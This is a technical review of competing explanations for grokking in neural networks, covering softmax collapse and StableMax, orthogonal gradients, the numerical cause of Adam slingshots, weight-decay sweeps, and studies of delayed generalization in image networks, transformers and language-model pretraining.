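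Lyle and colleagues conclude that the norm influences grokking mainly through the effective learning rate. In fixed-norm experiments by Truong, Doan and colleagues, the time to grok depended far more on the norm than on the learning rate, which suggests that the norm has a larger role. If only the ratio of the two mattered, changing either by the same proportion should have had a similar effect. Their network had no normalization, so the norm also changed the size of its logits, an effect that the effective learning rate does not capture.

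### Steady drift and sudden jumps

Like the slingshot account, this one attributes the delay to how the optimizer moves the weights after the network has fitted its training data. The evidence for both accounts has the same weakness, because raising Adam's epsilon and amplifying slow gradients also change the step size.

The slingshot, Grokfast and effective learning rate accounts differ on what kind of movement is useful. Slingshots change the features in bursts and occur only with certain adaptive optimizers. Grokfast reinforces a direction shared by many successive gradients. The effective learning rate account also applies to plain gradient descent. Weight growth leads up to a slingshot but lowers the effective learning rate, so it plays opposite roles in those two accounts.

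In the sparse-parity test of slingshots, random jumps helped almost as much as slingshots did. This result is easier to explain if the size of the change matters than if the benefit depends on following the slow part of the gradient.

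## Rounding errors in the loss: the numerical account of 2025 and what it did to the slingshot

The optimizer accounts try to explain how a network keeps changing after it has fitted its training data. In January 2025, Lucas Prieto and colleagues at Imperial College London asked why it so often stops. Many networks trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay memorize their examples and never generalize. Their paper, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, attributes this failure to rounding errors. As the logits grow, the computer rounds part of the gradient to exactly zero, which the paper calls softmax collapse.

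### How the gradient disappears

Prieto and colleagues use the term "naive loss minimization" for a network that has fitted its training data and keeps lowering its loss just by enlarging its logits. In a homogeneous network, scaling up all the weights by the same factor has exactly this effect. After their networks had fitted the training data, the updates pointed more and more in the direction that scales up the weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and that direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction.

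Let m be the lead of the correct logit over the wrong ones. With two possible answers, it is the difference between the two logits. The softmax then gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the gradient of the loss for the correct logit is

1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1.

A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent above 1 is 1 + 2^(−23). Adding less than half that spacing to 1 leaves 1. The sum 1 + e^(−m) therefore rounds to 1 when e^(−m) is below 2^(−24), which happens when m exceeds 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the limit for three formats:

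| Number format | Significant binary digits | Lead at which the gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (a 16-bit format) | 8 | 5.5 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 |

Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one's logit is higher by 17. The exact gradients are about −0.00000004 for the correct logit and +0.00000004 for the wrong one. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first becomes 1 − 1 = 0, while the second stays nonzero because computing it doesn't involve subtracting 1. Training then stops raising the correct logit and only lowers the wrong one.

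Higher precision only postpones the problem. Logits at the 32-bit limit have to grow by a factor of 2.2 to reach the 64-bit limit. In a homogeneous network with three layers of weights, a 30 percent increase in every weight is enough.

### Generalizing without weight decay

Prieto and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers and a one-layer transformer, both without weight decay. When the fully connected network was trained on 40 percent of the addition table modulo 113, its test accuracy never rose above chance. With more training data, it began to rise but stopped when softmax collapse began. The collapse came earliest with 16-bit softmax calculations and latest with 64-bit ones. On the smallest training set, it came before test accuracy improved at all, even with 64-bit calculations.

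To check that the missing gradients were responsible, the researchers took a network that was generalizing and removed the gradients of the correct answers from epoch 6,000 onwards. Its test accuracy stopped improving. They got the same pattern of progress and collapse with SGD when they divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient, so the effect doesn't depend on Adam.

They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. The result is StableMax:

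StableMax(xᵢ) = s(xᵢ) ÷ sum of all s(xⱼ), where
s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

With two logits of 10 and −10, the softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.000000002, which is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. StableMax gives it a probability of 1/122, or about 0.008. Under the softmax, the wrong answer's probability is lost once the logits reach about 8.3 and −8.3, but under StableMax they would have to reach about 4,095 and −4,095.

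With StableMax, the fully connected network grokked without weight decay on 40 percent of the addition table, where it had previously stayed at chance. It also grokked on sparse parity, and Prieto and colleagues report generalization in transformers too. The weight norm rose substantially in these runs. Networks that had learned addition had output weights concentrated on a few waves, as in networks trained with weight decay, though the researchers call this evidence superficial.

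StableMax prevents rounding errors, but it also enlarges the gradient for confident answers. At logits of 8 and −8, just short of the collapse, its gradient is about 12,000 times that of the softmax. A network could therefore generalize sooner simply because of these larger gradients. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1, also prevented the collapse, but the network didn't generalize fully.

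StableMax is also not a better way to train networks in general. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, it lowered accuracy from 69.3 to 65.9 percent. On text from Wikipedia, it lowered how often the correct word was among a language model's top five predictions from 60.5 to 51.9 percent.

### Removing growth from the gradient

The second remedy removes the part of the gradient that only enlarges or shrinks the weights. If θ is the list of weights and g the gradient, the optimizer uses

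g − (θ · g ÷ θ · θ) θ.

For θ = (3, 4) and g = (−2, −1), θ · g is −10 and θ · θ is 25, so the new gradient is (−2, −1) + 0.4 × (3, 4) = (−0.8, 0.6). This is perpendicular to θ. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step lengthens θ from 5 to 5.20, while a step using the new gradient lengthens it only to 5.001.

Prieto and colleagues call the method ⊥Grad, pronounced "ortho-grad". Combined with SGD, it brought a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 to 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps, again without weight decay. In a fully connected network learning modular addition, training and test accuracy reached 100 percent at almost the same time. This supports their second claim, that growing logits delay generalization even before rounding stops it.

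"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" reinterprets weight decay accordingly. Early in training, enlarging the logits lowers the cross-entropy loss by more than it raises the weight penalty, so the weights keep growing. Eventually the two effects balance, and only changes in the weights' direction still lower the total. Weight decay thus permits generalization after a period of growth, whereas ⊥Grad prevents the growth from the start.

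The same reasoning may explain why *Omnigrok* found a weaker effect on MNIST with cross-entropy than with squared error. When Prieto and colleagues repeated the cross-entropy experiment with initial weights 100 times the usual size, nearly all training examples were in collapse from the start. Test accuracy jumped only after weight decay had reduced the logits enough to restore some gradients.

But ⊥Grad also keeps the effective learning rate from falling, because it limits the growth of the weights. Its success therefore doesn't show whether large logits or small relative steps cause the delay. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that the effective learning rate needs further study.

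Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the weight norm from the size of the logits by holding the norm constant and dividing the logits by a fixed number before computing the loss. The network learned addition modulo 59 with a weight decay of 1.

| Weight norm | Logits divided by | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| Norm at which free networks grokked | 1 | 3,675 |
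| 15% higher | 1 | 12,600 |
| 15% higher | 1.3 | 6,825 |
| 15% higher | 1.5 | 4,700 |
| 15% higher | 1.7 | 3,450 |

Restoring the logits to their original size removed 83 percent of the extra grokking time modulo 59 and 89 percent modulo 97. The time to memorize the training set hardly changed. So in these networks a larger norm delayed grokking mainly by enlarging the logits. With squared error, the targets fix the final size of the logits, so dividing the logits barely changed it. A larger norm still slowed grokking, but through another mechanism.

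No training examples had collapsed in the run with the 15 percent higher norm and undivided logits, so large logits can slow grokking without any rounding to zero. When Truong raised the norm to 25 percent above its original value, 31 percent of the examples did collapse in 32-bit arithmetic, and the network grokked after about 25,400 steps. In 64-bit arithmetic, the network had not grokked after 60,000 steps. Rounding errors seem to have sped up generalization in this case, the opposite of what Prieto and colleagues found without weight decay.

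⊥Grad can help only if the gradient has a sizeable component along the weights. *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (2026) tested it on digit images, some of them mislabeled. On small training sets, ⊥Grad changed how the network memorized. On the full MNIST set, the gradient was already almost perpendicular to the weights, so ⊥Grad had a weaker effect, and the final weight norm was larger than without it.

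### The rounding error behind the slingshot

There had been an early hint that rounding also causes slingshots, the repeated cycles of last-layer growth and loss spikes under Adam. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* mentions that lowering the precision of the loss calculation was enough to produce them in a one-layer transformer. Prieto and colleagues suspected a connection with softmax collapse but did not settle the question.

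In May 2026, Liu, Cao and colleagues tested the connection directly in *Grokking or Glitching?*. The spikes disappeared when they used 64-bit arithmetic for only the logits and the loss and kept the network's weights in 32-bit.

Their explanation starts from the last layer. Each possible answer has its own list of output weights, and its logit is the product of that list with the network's features. Let W be the average of these lists over all K answers, and μ the average of the features over the training examples. The cycle then runs as follows:

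1. In exact arithmetic, the gradients of an example's logits add up to zero, so training leaves W unchanged. After softmax collapse, the correct answer's negative gradient is missing and the others add up to a small positive number, ε.
2. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes W by −(learning rate × ε ÷ K) × μ.
3. The features in turn receive a push in the direction of −W. W and μ come to point in opposite directions, and each makes the other grow. As long as ε changes slowly, the growth is exponential.
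4. At first this growth lowers all the logits together, which leaves the answers unchanged. But examples with more probability left on wrong answers drift faster, so the features of examples with the same answer spread apart. Eventually the correct logit's lead in some example falls below the rounding limit.
5. The missing gradient suddenly returns. Adam's running average of squared gradients has become tiny in the meantime, so the next step is very large and the loss spikes.

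Liu, Cao and colleagues call the growth in steps 1 to 3 "numerical feature inflation". This mechanism explains why the last layer grows so fast and why the growth ends abruptly, which the original slingshot account did not explain.

They also estimated the size of the jump. Before a spike, the average gradient was about 0.000000003, and the returning gradient is at least about 0.00000012. With averaging factors of 0.9 and 0.95, Adam's average gradient becomes 0.000000015, and the square root of its average squared gradient becomes 0.000000027. At a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual epsilon, the step is about 0.0004. Measured updates in the last layer clustered at 0.0004 and −0.0004 during a spike, compared with a typical 0.00001 before it.

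Several further tests agree with this mechanism. Subtracting the average logit gradient from each logit's gradient, which makes the gradients add up to zero again, eliminated the spikes. So did placing batch normalization, which subtracts the average features, directly before the last layer. The researchers also switched from Adam to plain gradient descent once the loss had reached zero, with a learning rate of 100,000 to match Adam's largest possible multiplier. A spike occurred at about the same epoch as under Adam, but training never recovered. Adam is thus needed to provide the large steps and to recover afterwards, but not to start a slingshot.

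The results also count against curvature as the cause of the slingshot, which Thilak and colleagues had suspected. Liu, Cao and colleagues proved that the curvature of the cross-entropy loss approaches zero as the network becomes certain of its answers. That alone doesn't rule out a curvature instability, because the curvature at which Adam becomes unstable also falls when gradients shrink. A run with a narrow network is stronger evidence. Its loss oscillated early in training and spiked late in 32-bit arithmetic, but switching to 64-bit removed only the late spikes, so the two kinds of instability have different causes.

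The proof of exponential growth assumes that all examples with the same answer have nearly identical features, which is roughly true late in training. It also assumes that the features can move in any direction. Liu, Cao and colleagues concede that this may oversimplify shallow networks.

### Generalization without the spikes

Liu, Cao and colleagues suggest that the spikes in their division runs raised test accuracy by pushing the network out of its current solution and letting it reach a more general one. The runs fit this explanation, but we can't tell from a network that had spikes how accurate it would have been without them.

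Barron and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that comparison in October 2026 by computing the same loss more carefully. In exact arithmetic, the correct logit's gradient can also be written as

−e^(−m) ÷ (1 + e^(−m)).

This form avoids subtracting 1 from a number close to 1. At a lead of 18, the usual formula gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, while this one gives −0.000000015 and stays accurate up to a lead of about 88. Unlike StableMax, the correction leaves the loss function unchanged. Maaz found that the first published code returned invalid gradients when one logit was enormously larger than the rest. Barron and colleagues fixed this. They said an AI agent had probably introduced the error while simplifying the code for publication, so it had not affected their results.

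Their networks generalized better without slingshots. A comparison on addition modulo 31, with a weight decay of 1 and 32-bit arithmetic, also helps to separate the effect of the spikes from that of the missing gradients:

| Method | Test accuracy, epsilon = 10^(−8) | Test accuracy, epsilon = 10^(−12) | Final lead, epsilon = 10^(−12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 94.3% | 96.4% | 15.1 |
| Corrected loss | 100.0% | 99.6% | 27.4 |
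| Logit gradients forced to sum to zero | 97.9% | 48.9% | 18.9 |
| StableMax | 97.3% | 95.6% | 5,661 |

Forcing the gradients to sum to zero removes the spikes but restores only 1/31 of the correct logit's missing gradient. With this change, at the smaller epsilon, the network got stuck and answered only about half the test examples correctly. Test accuracy was much higher with the standard loss, which produced spikes, and highest with the correct gradients. This fits a suggestion by Prieto and colleagues that slingshots can help by keeping the collapse from becoming complete, in which case the spikes partly repair damage from the rounding error that causes them.

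Barron and colleagues also explain why slingshots are common at Adam's default epsilon. Once a network has memorized its data, its gradients shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−m). When they fall below epsilon, Adam can no longer scale them up to full-sized steps, and weight decay stops the lead from growing. This happens at a lead of about

ln(1 ÷ epsilon).

At the default epsilon of 10^(−8), the formula gives a lead of 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6. At 10^(−7) it gives 16.1, just below the limit, and the standard loss settles without spikes. Without weight decay, nothing holds the lead at the formula's value, so it keeps rising. A large epsilon can also stop learning on its own. Prieto and colleagues saw grokking stall before any softmax collapse when epsilon was too large, which supports the suspicion that Thilak's high-epsilon runs failed partly because the network's weights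 were changing too slowly.

The original slingshot setting still needs a direct test. Thilak and colleagues trained transformers on division, while Barron and colleagues' runs without weight decay used two-layer networks on other operations and an epsilon of 10^(−16). In networks that normalize their features before the last layer, each spike enlarges the weights and so reduces the effective learning rate. Barron and colleagues think this accidental slowdown made slingshots appear helpful in the earlier work.

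### What exact arithmetic leaves unexplained

Softmax collapse explains why training can stop before a network generalizes, but not why further training should lead to a general rule. That explanation has to come from other theories, such as Lyu and colleagues' account of late margin growth. Prieto and colleagues add that rounding can cut this growth short.

Even if the softmax is computed exactly, plain gradient descent may get stuck. A weight of 1 stored in 32-bit arithmetic doesn't change if the step is smaller than about 0.00000003. Prieto and colleagues trained a network with SGD on addition modulo 113 and found that, as gradients shrank, a growing share of the updates were too small to change the weights. This kept them from showing grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Adam largely avoids the problem by scaling up small gradients.

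The account is more clearly limited under squared error, which has no softmax to collapse and whose fixed targets keep the logits from growing without end. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why Gromov's and Kumar's shallow networks could generalize without weight decay. But those networks still generalized late, and rounding in the softmax can't have caused the delay. In the same settings, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize at all under squared error, and softmax collapse can't explain that failure either.

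## How the accounts fare in direct comparisons and in larger models, 2024 to 2026

Most experiments on grokking vary one suspected cause, and their networks differ from study to study in design, optimizer and weight decay. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) varied depth, network type, weight decay and activation function (the nonlinear step each neuron applies to its input) on a single task, addition modulo 97. The networks learned from 1,882 pairs of numbers, 20 percent of all possible pairs. The fully connected networks used SGD with momentum, and the transformers used AdamW.

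Weight decay had the clearest effect. These are the results for fully connected networks with four hidden layers:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking delay (steps) | Delay × decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
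| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | never fitted the training data | – |

The last column barely changes, so the delay was nearly inversely proportional to weight decay over a twentyfold range, as the weight-norm account and the theorem by Lyu and colleagues predict. The transformers were less regular, with a mean delay that fell from about 203,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1 to 35,000 at 0.5, rose to 65,000 at 2, and fell to 24,000 at 5.

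Manir and Rupa note that the best weight decay setting for the transformers was 5,000 times that for the fully connected networks. Most of this difference comes from how common software applies the setting. With the learning rates and momentum they used, the best settings remove about 0.5 percent of each weight per step in the transformers and about 0.03 percent in the fully connected networks, a difference of about 17 times.

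The result on depth is much weaker. Four of five networks with two hidden layers grokked, none of five with four layers did, and three of five with eight layers did. Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need a stabilizing design. But the four-layer networks never fitted their training data, so they couldn't grok. With weaker weight decay, a higher learning rate and twice the width, all five grokked. The eight-layer networks also differed from the others in width, normalization and internal connections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

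The abstract also reports that the gap between transformers and fully connected networks nearly disappears under "matched hyperparameters", with a ratio of 1.11, but the optimizers and weight decays differed. When each network used its best weight decay, the mean delay was 50,800 steps for the transformer and 26,800 for the fully connected network, a ratio of 1.90. Manir and Rupa attribute the smaller earlier gap to a poor choice of weight decay for the transformer, but the transformer's mean was 50,800 both times. The gap widened because the fully connected network became faster. The transformer's delays also varied so much that five runs can't establish a difference.

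Their proposed norm threshold rests on even fewer runs. In five networks of the same width, each trained once, the typical size of a weight at grokking was between 0.016 and 0.025. From this they infer that networks generalize once the norm falls to a fixed level. But the lowest and highest values came from the same transformer trained with different weight decay settings. Truong, Doan and colleagues had also held networks at fixed norms and seen them grok at every one. The values may be similar only because the gradient and weight decay balance there.

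The trigonometric account did better, because the embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies. Five frequencies accounted for 98.5 percent of the embeddings' energy in a transformer and about 75 percent in each of two fully connected networks with different activation functions.

Some of the paper's attributions are wrong. It credits Kumar and colleagues with an explanation based on weight decay, though their main examples grokked without any. It also cites them for "negative learning momentum" (NLM), a harmful part of the gradient. Prieto and colleagues, whom the paper doesn't cite, introduced the abbreviation NLM for naive loss minimization. The paper's statement that its results agree with Kumar's therefore doesn't support the lazy-to-rich account.

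### Why the moment of grokking can mislead

A measurement at the moment of grokking may describe a network that is still changing. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested this with the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of independent patterns they use:

effective rank = exp(−sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the square of the ith singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. Two equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90 percent of the total and the other 10 percent, it is about 1.4.

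Truong trained two-layer networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, with six random seeds for each setting. He held the weight norm at various multiples of the value at which unconstrained networks grok, and counted a network as having grokked when its test accuracy reached 90 percent. At that moment, the effective rank was typically 3.3 times its final value.

Two networks trained on addition had similar effective ranks when they grokked but very different ones by the end of training. Comparing them only at grokking would wrongly suggest that they had learned equally complicated solutions. At the free grokking norm, the effective rank was 46 when the network grokked and 42 at the end of training. At a norm 5 percent higher, it fell from 48 to 12.

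On addition, the compression ended about 18,000 steps after the networks grokked, roughly as long as they had taken to grok. Transformers showed the same problem to a lesser degree, with ranks at grokking typically 1.3 to 1.5 times their final values. When the norm was not fixed, the effective rank also fell after grokking on addition, multiplication and parity.

Compression that happens after generalization can't have caused it, which complicates explanations in which falling complexity makes a network generalize. But the order depends on the network. In a transformer without layer normalization, 87 percent of the compression came before grokking. When Truong added layer normalization and changed nothing else, the share fell to 25 percent. He rejected his hypothesis that normalization delays compression by making the network insensitive to the size of its inputs, because a control that normalized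 only the embeddings didn't reproduce the effect.

The choice of quantity also matters. Truong cites a measure of how well a network's waves are synchronized, which reaches its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. Even a long run may not reach the final value. In some networks with weak decay, the rank levelled off at about 22 after grokking and dropped to about 4 much later. Truong names no published study that reached a wrong conclusion this way, but Manir and Rupa's norm threshold also relies on values taken at the moment of grokking.

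Interventions give better evidence about causes than snapshots do. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, describes a 2025 experiment by Han and colleagues on two suspected causes of generalization. One was neural collapse, in which the features of all examples with the same answer converge to a single point. Suppressing it did not stop networks from generalizing. The other was flatness, which Power and colleagues had only shown to correlate with generalization. Keeping networks away from flat solutions delayed generalization, even in some settings where there had been no delay before.

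### Image networks that become robust late

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked for grokking in image networks with ordinary initial weights. Accuracy on normal test images rose without the long delay typical of grokking, so they also tested the networks on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead the network. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to classify these correctly only after about 10,000 steps. After 200,000 steps, it did almost as well on them as on normal images.

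Humayun and colleagues call this effect "delayed robustness" and consider it a form of grokking. It isn't grokking in the strict sense, because accuracy on normal test images had already risen. The adversarial test also changes during training, since the researchers generate new adversarial examples for the network's current weights. They did find strict grokking in two familiar cases, modular addition and MNIST with initial weights eight times the usual size.

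Humayun and colleagues explain both kinds of delay geometrically. A ReLU network divides its input space into many small regions and is linear within each. The borders between regions are where neurons switch on or off. Humayun and colleagues counted the borders near each image. The count rose while the network fitted its training data. It later fell as borders moved away from the images and towards the boundaries between classes. The fall always began before the delayed improvement.

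The count is a useful progress measure, but it doesn't explain the delay. Humayun and colleagues concede that they don't know why the borders move so late. Weight decay sometimes sped up this movement and sometimes slowed it. Batch normalization, which is common in image networks, prevented delayed robustness or postponed it greatly, so the "always" in the title "Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why" is too strong.

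### Facts that a transformer has to combine

Reasoning about facts offers a closer parallel to modular arithmetic. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Boshi Wang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on atomic facts, like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on inferred facts that combine them, like "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They tested the networks on inferred facts missing from the training data. The networks learned to derive these only long after fitting the training set, so they grokked in the strict sense, on a task closer to language than modular arithmetic is.

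The speed of generalization depended on the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, and hardly at all on dataset size. This fits the circuit efficiency explanation but not a fixed critical number of examples. Suppose each fact takes the same capacity to store and the rule for combining facts takes almost none. With 1,000 atomic and 5,000 inferred facts, a memorizing network stores 6,000 facts and one that uses the rule stores 1,000. Doubling the whole dataset leaves this six-to-one ratio unchanged, but doubling only the inferred facts raises it to eleven to one. In modular addition, the rule needs no stored facts, so the number of examples matters by itself.

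The rule was also less general than the test accuracy suggests. The Decoder's *transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning* describes a harder test that used atomic facts the networks had learned but never seen as part of an inferred fact. The networks could compare these facts but couldn't chain them together. In 2025, *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* described a third stage in which networks trained on symbolic facts eventually generalized beyond the combinations seen in training. Their success on the second step of the chain depended on having seen particular kinds of combination during training.

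### Language-model pretraining

Language models usually see each text about once, so strict grokking, in which a model fits a fixed training set long before it generalizes, is hard to define for them. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model, saved at different stages of its training. They counted a text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they gave each version some extra training in following instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and college-level chemistry.

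The researchers report local grokking. They matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, and in each pair the test accuracy jumped some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for groups that the model memorized later. The researchers did not find a stage at which the model had memorized most of its data and then improved on most tasks.

Much of this pattern comes from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly every time and grouped them by when this began, so accuracy within a group is bound to rise around that time. The length of the delay also depends on which texts they paired with which questions. A low loss doesn't show that the model had stored a text, because the loss can level off before the model has trained on it. The pattern therefore isn't grokking in the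 strict sense, and it doesn't test any of the explanations developed for small networks.

The same researchers also looked inside the model for signs of continuing change. OLMoE consists of many subnetworks, called experts, and each input passes through only some of them. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the routes that different texts took became more alike. The average difference between routes correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98. These figures come from at most ten versions of one model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Still, it is evidence of reorganization that doesn't show up in the loss.

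Bertolotti and Cazzola describe an experiment that casts doubt on the competing-subnetworks account for language models. Bhaskar and colleagues looked in these models for competing subnetworks like those in the sparse-parity study by Merrill and colleagues. Instead, they found that the models first learned a core of simple heuristics, then generalized as they learned to combine them.

### Generalization that later disappears

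Networks can also lose the rule after learning it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, by Prakash and Martin, and an earlier version, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), describe networks that grokked and then got worse on the test set while still fitting their training data perfectly. The researchers call this anti-grokking. It differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced by removing training examples, because the training set stays the same.

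In the main experiment, a network with large initial weights learned from 1,000 MNIST digits without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about step 1,000,000 and had fallen to about 50 percent by step 10,000,000. That is well above the 10 percent expected by chance for ten digits, although the abstract describes the fall as a return to chance. With a weight decay of 0.01, accuracy dropped only slightly. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its ability to generalize.

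Prakash and Martin link the collapse to abnormally large weights, which they detect by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Shuffling destroys any learned arrangement, so the result should look like a random matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is predictable. An eigenvalue far above the predicted maximum means that some weights are unusually large or that their average has shifted. The MNIST network had no such outliers when it grokked, but after the collapse it had an average of 7.5 outliers in the first layer and one in the second.

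This is only a correlation, found with a diagnostic tool that Martin develops. Outliers also appeared with weight decay, two in the first layer and one in the second, but accuracy hardly fell. Rounding in the softmax can't explain the MNIST collapse either, because the network used squared error and 64-bit numbers. Still, the result shows that, at least without weight decay, explaining why a network reaches a general rule isn't enough to explain why it would stay there.

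### What researchers say about agreement

Researchers don't agree on a single explanation. In a survey published in June 2026, Bertolotti and Cazzola list ten proposed explanations and conclude that "no single mechanism fully explains the behavior", though several may act at different stages of training. They screened 241 papers that cite the original work by Power and colleagues and mention grokking in the title or abstract, kept 45, and then added related works.

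In August 2026, Leon wrote that nobody had proposed a unified explanation. Leon suggests the accounts may describe the same process at different levels. For instance, weight decay could drive the changes in a network, while feature learning describes how its internal representation changes and the trigonometric algorithm describes the solution it finally learns. If so, evidence for one account wouldn't count against the others.

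The survey shows that even basic questions are unsettled, such as whether networks need weight decay to generalize. It lists eight works in which they generalized without it and three that found it necessary. These results conflict less than the counts suggest, because they come from different losses, optimizers and training times. A network that needs weight decay to generalize within 40,000 steps might not need it in a longer run. The survey also misattributes the rounding-error account of Prieto and colleagues to Beck and colleagues.

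The lazy-to-rich account is the strongest candidate to unify the others. Nam and colleagues treat grokking as a special case of lazy training and trace the effects of initial weights, output scale and targets to a single ratio. In the theorem by Lyu and colleagues, weight decay is what ends lazy training. Bertolotti and Cazzola find "little evidence against" the idea that lazy training causes the delay, but they add that it does little to explain why a network generalizes afterwards.

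Their own summary nevertheless lists two findings as inconsistent with it. The first, Golechha's run with negative weight decay, is a weak objection because Kumar's networks also grokked while their norm rose. The second is Wang and colleagues' finding that a larger dataset did not shorten the delay. This doesn't refute Kumar and colleagues either, because they never derived how the delay should depend on the amount of data.

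Other evidence is harder to explain by a move from lazy to rich training. Linear models can generalize late even though their features never change, and the transformers that Singh and colleagues studied changed their features throughout training. Kumar and colleagues claimed only that such a move is sufficient for delayed generalization.
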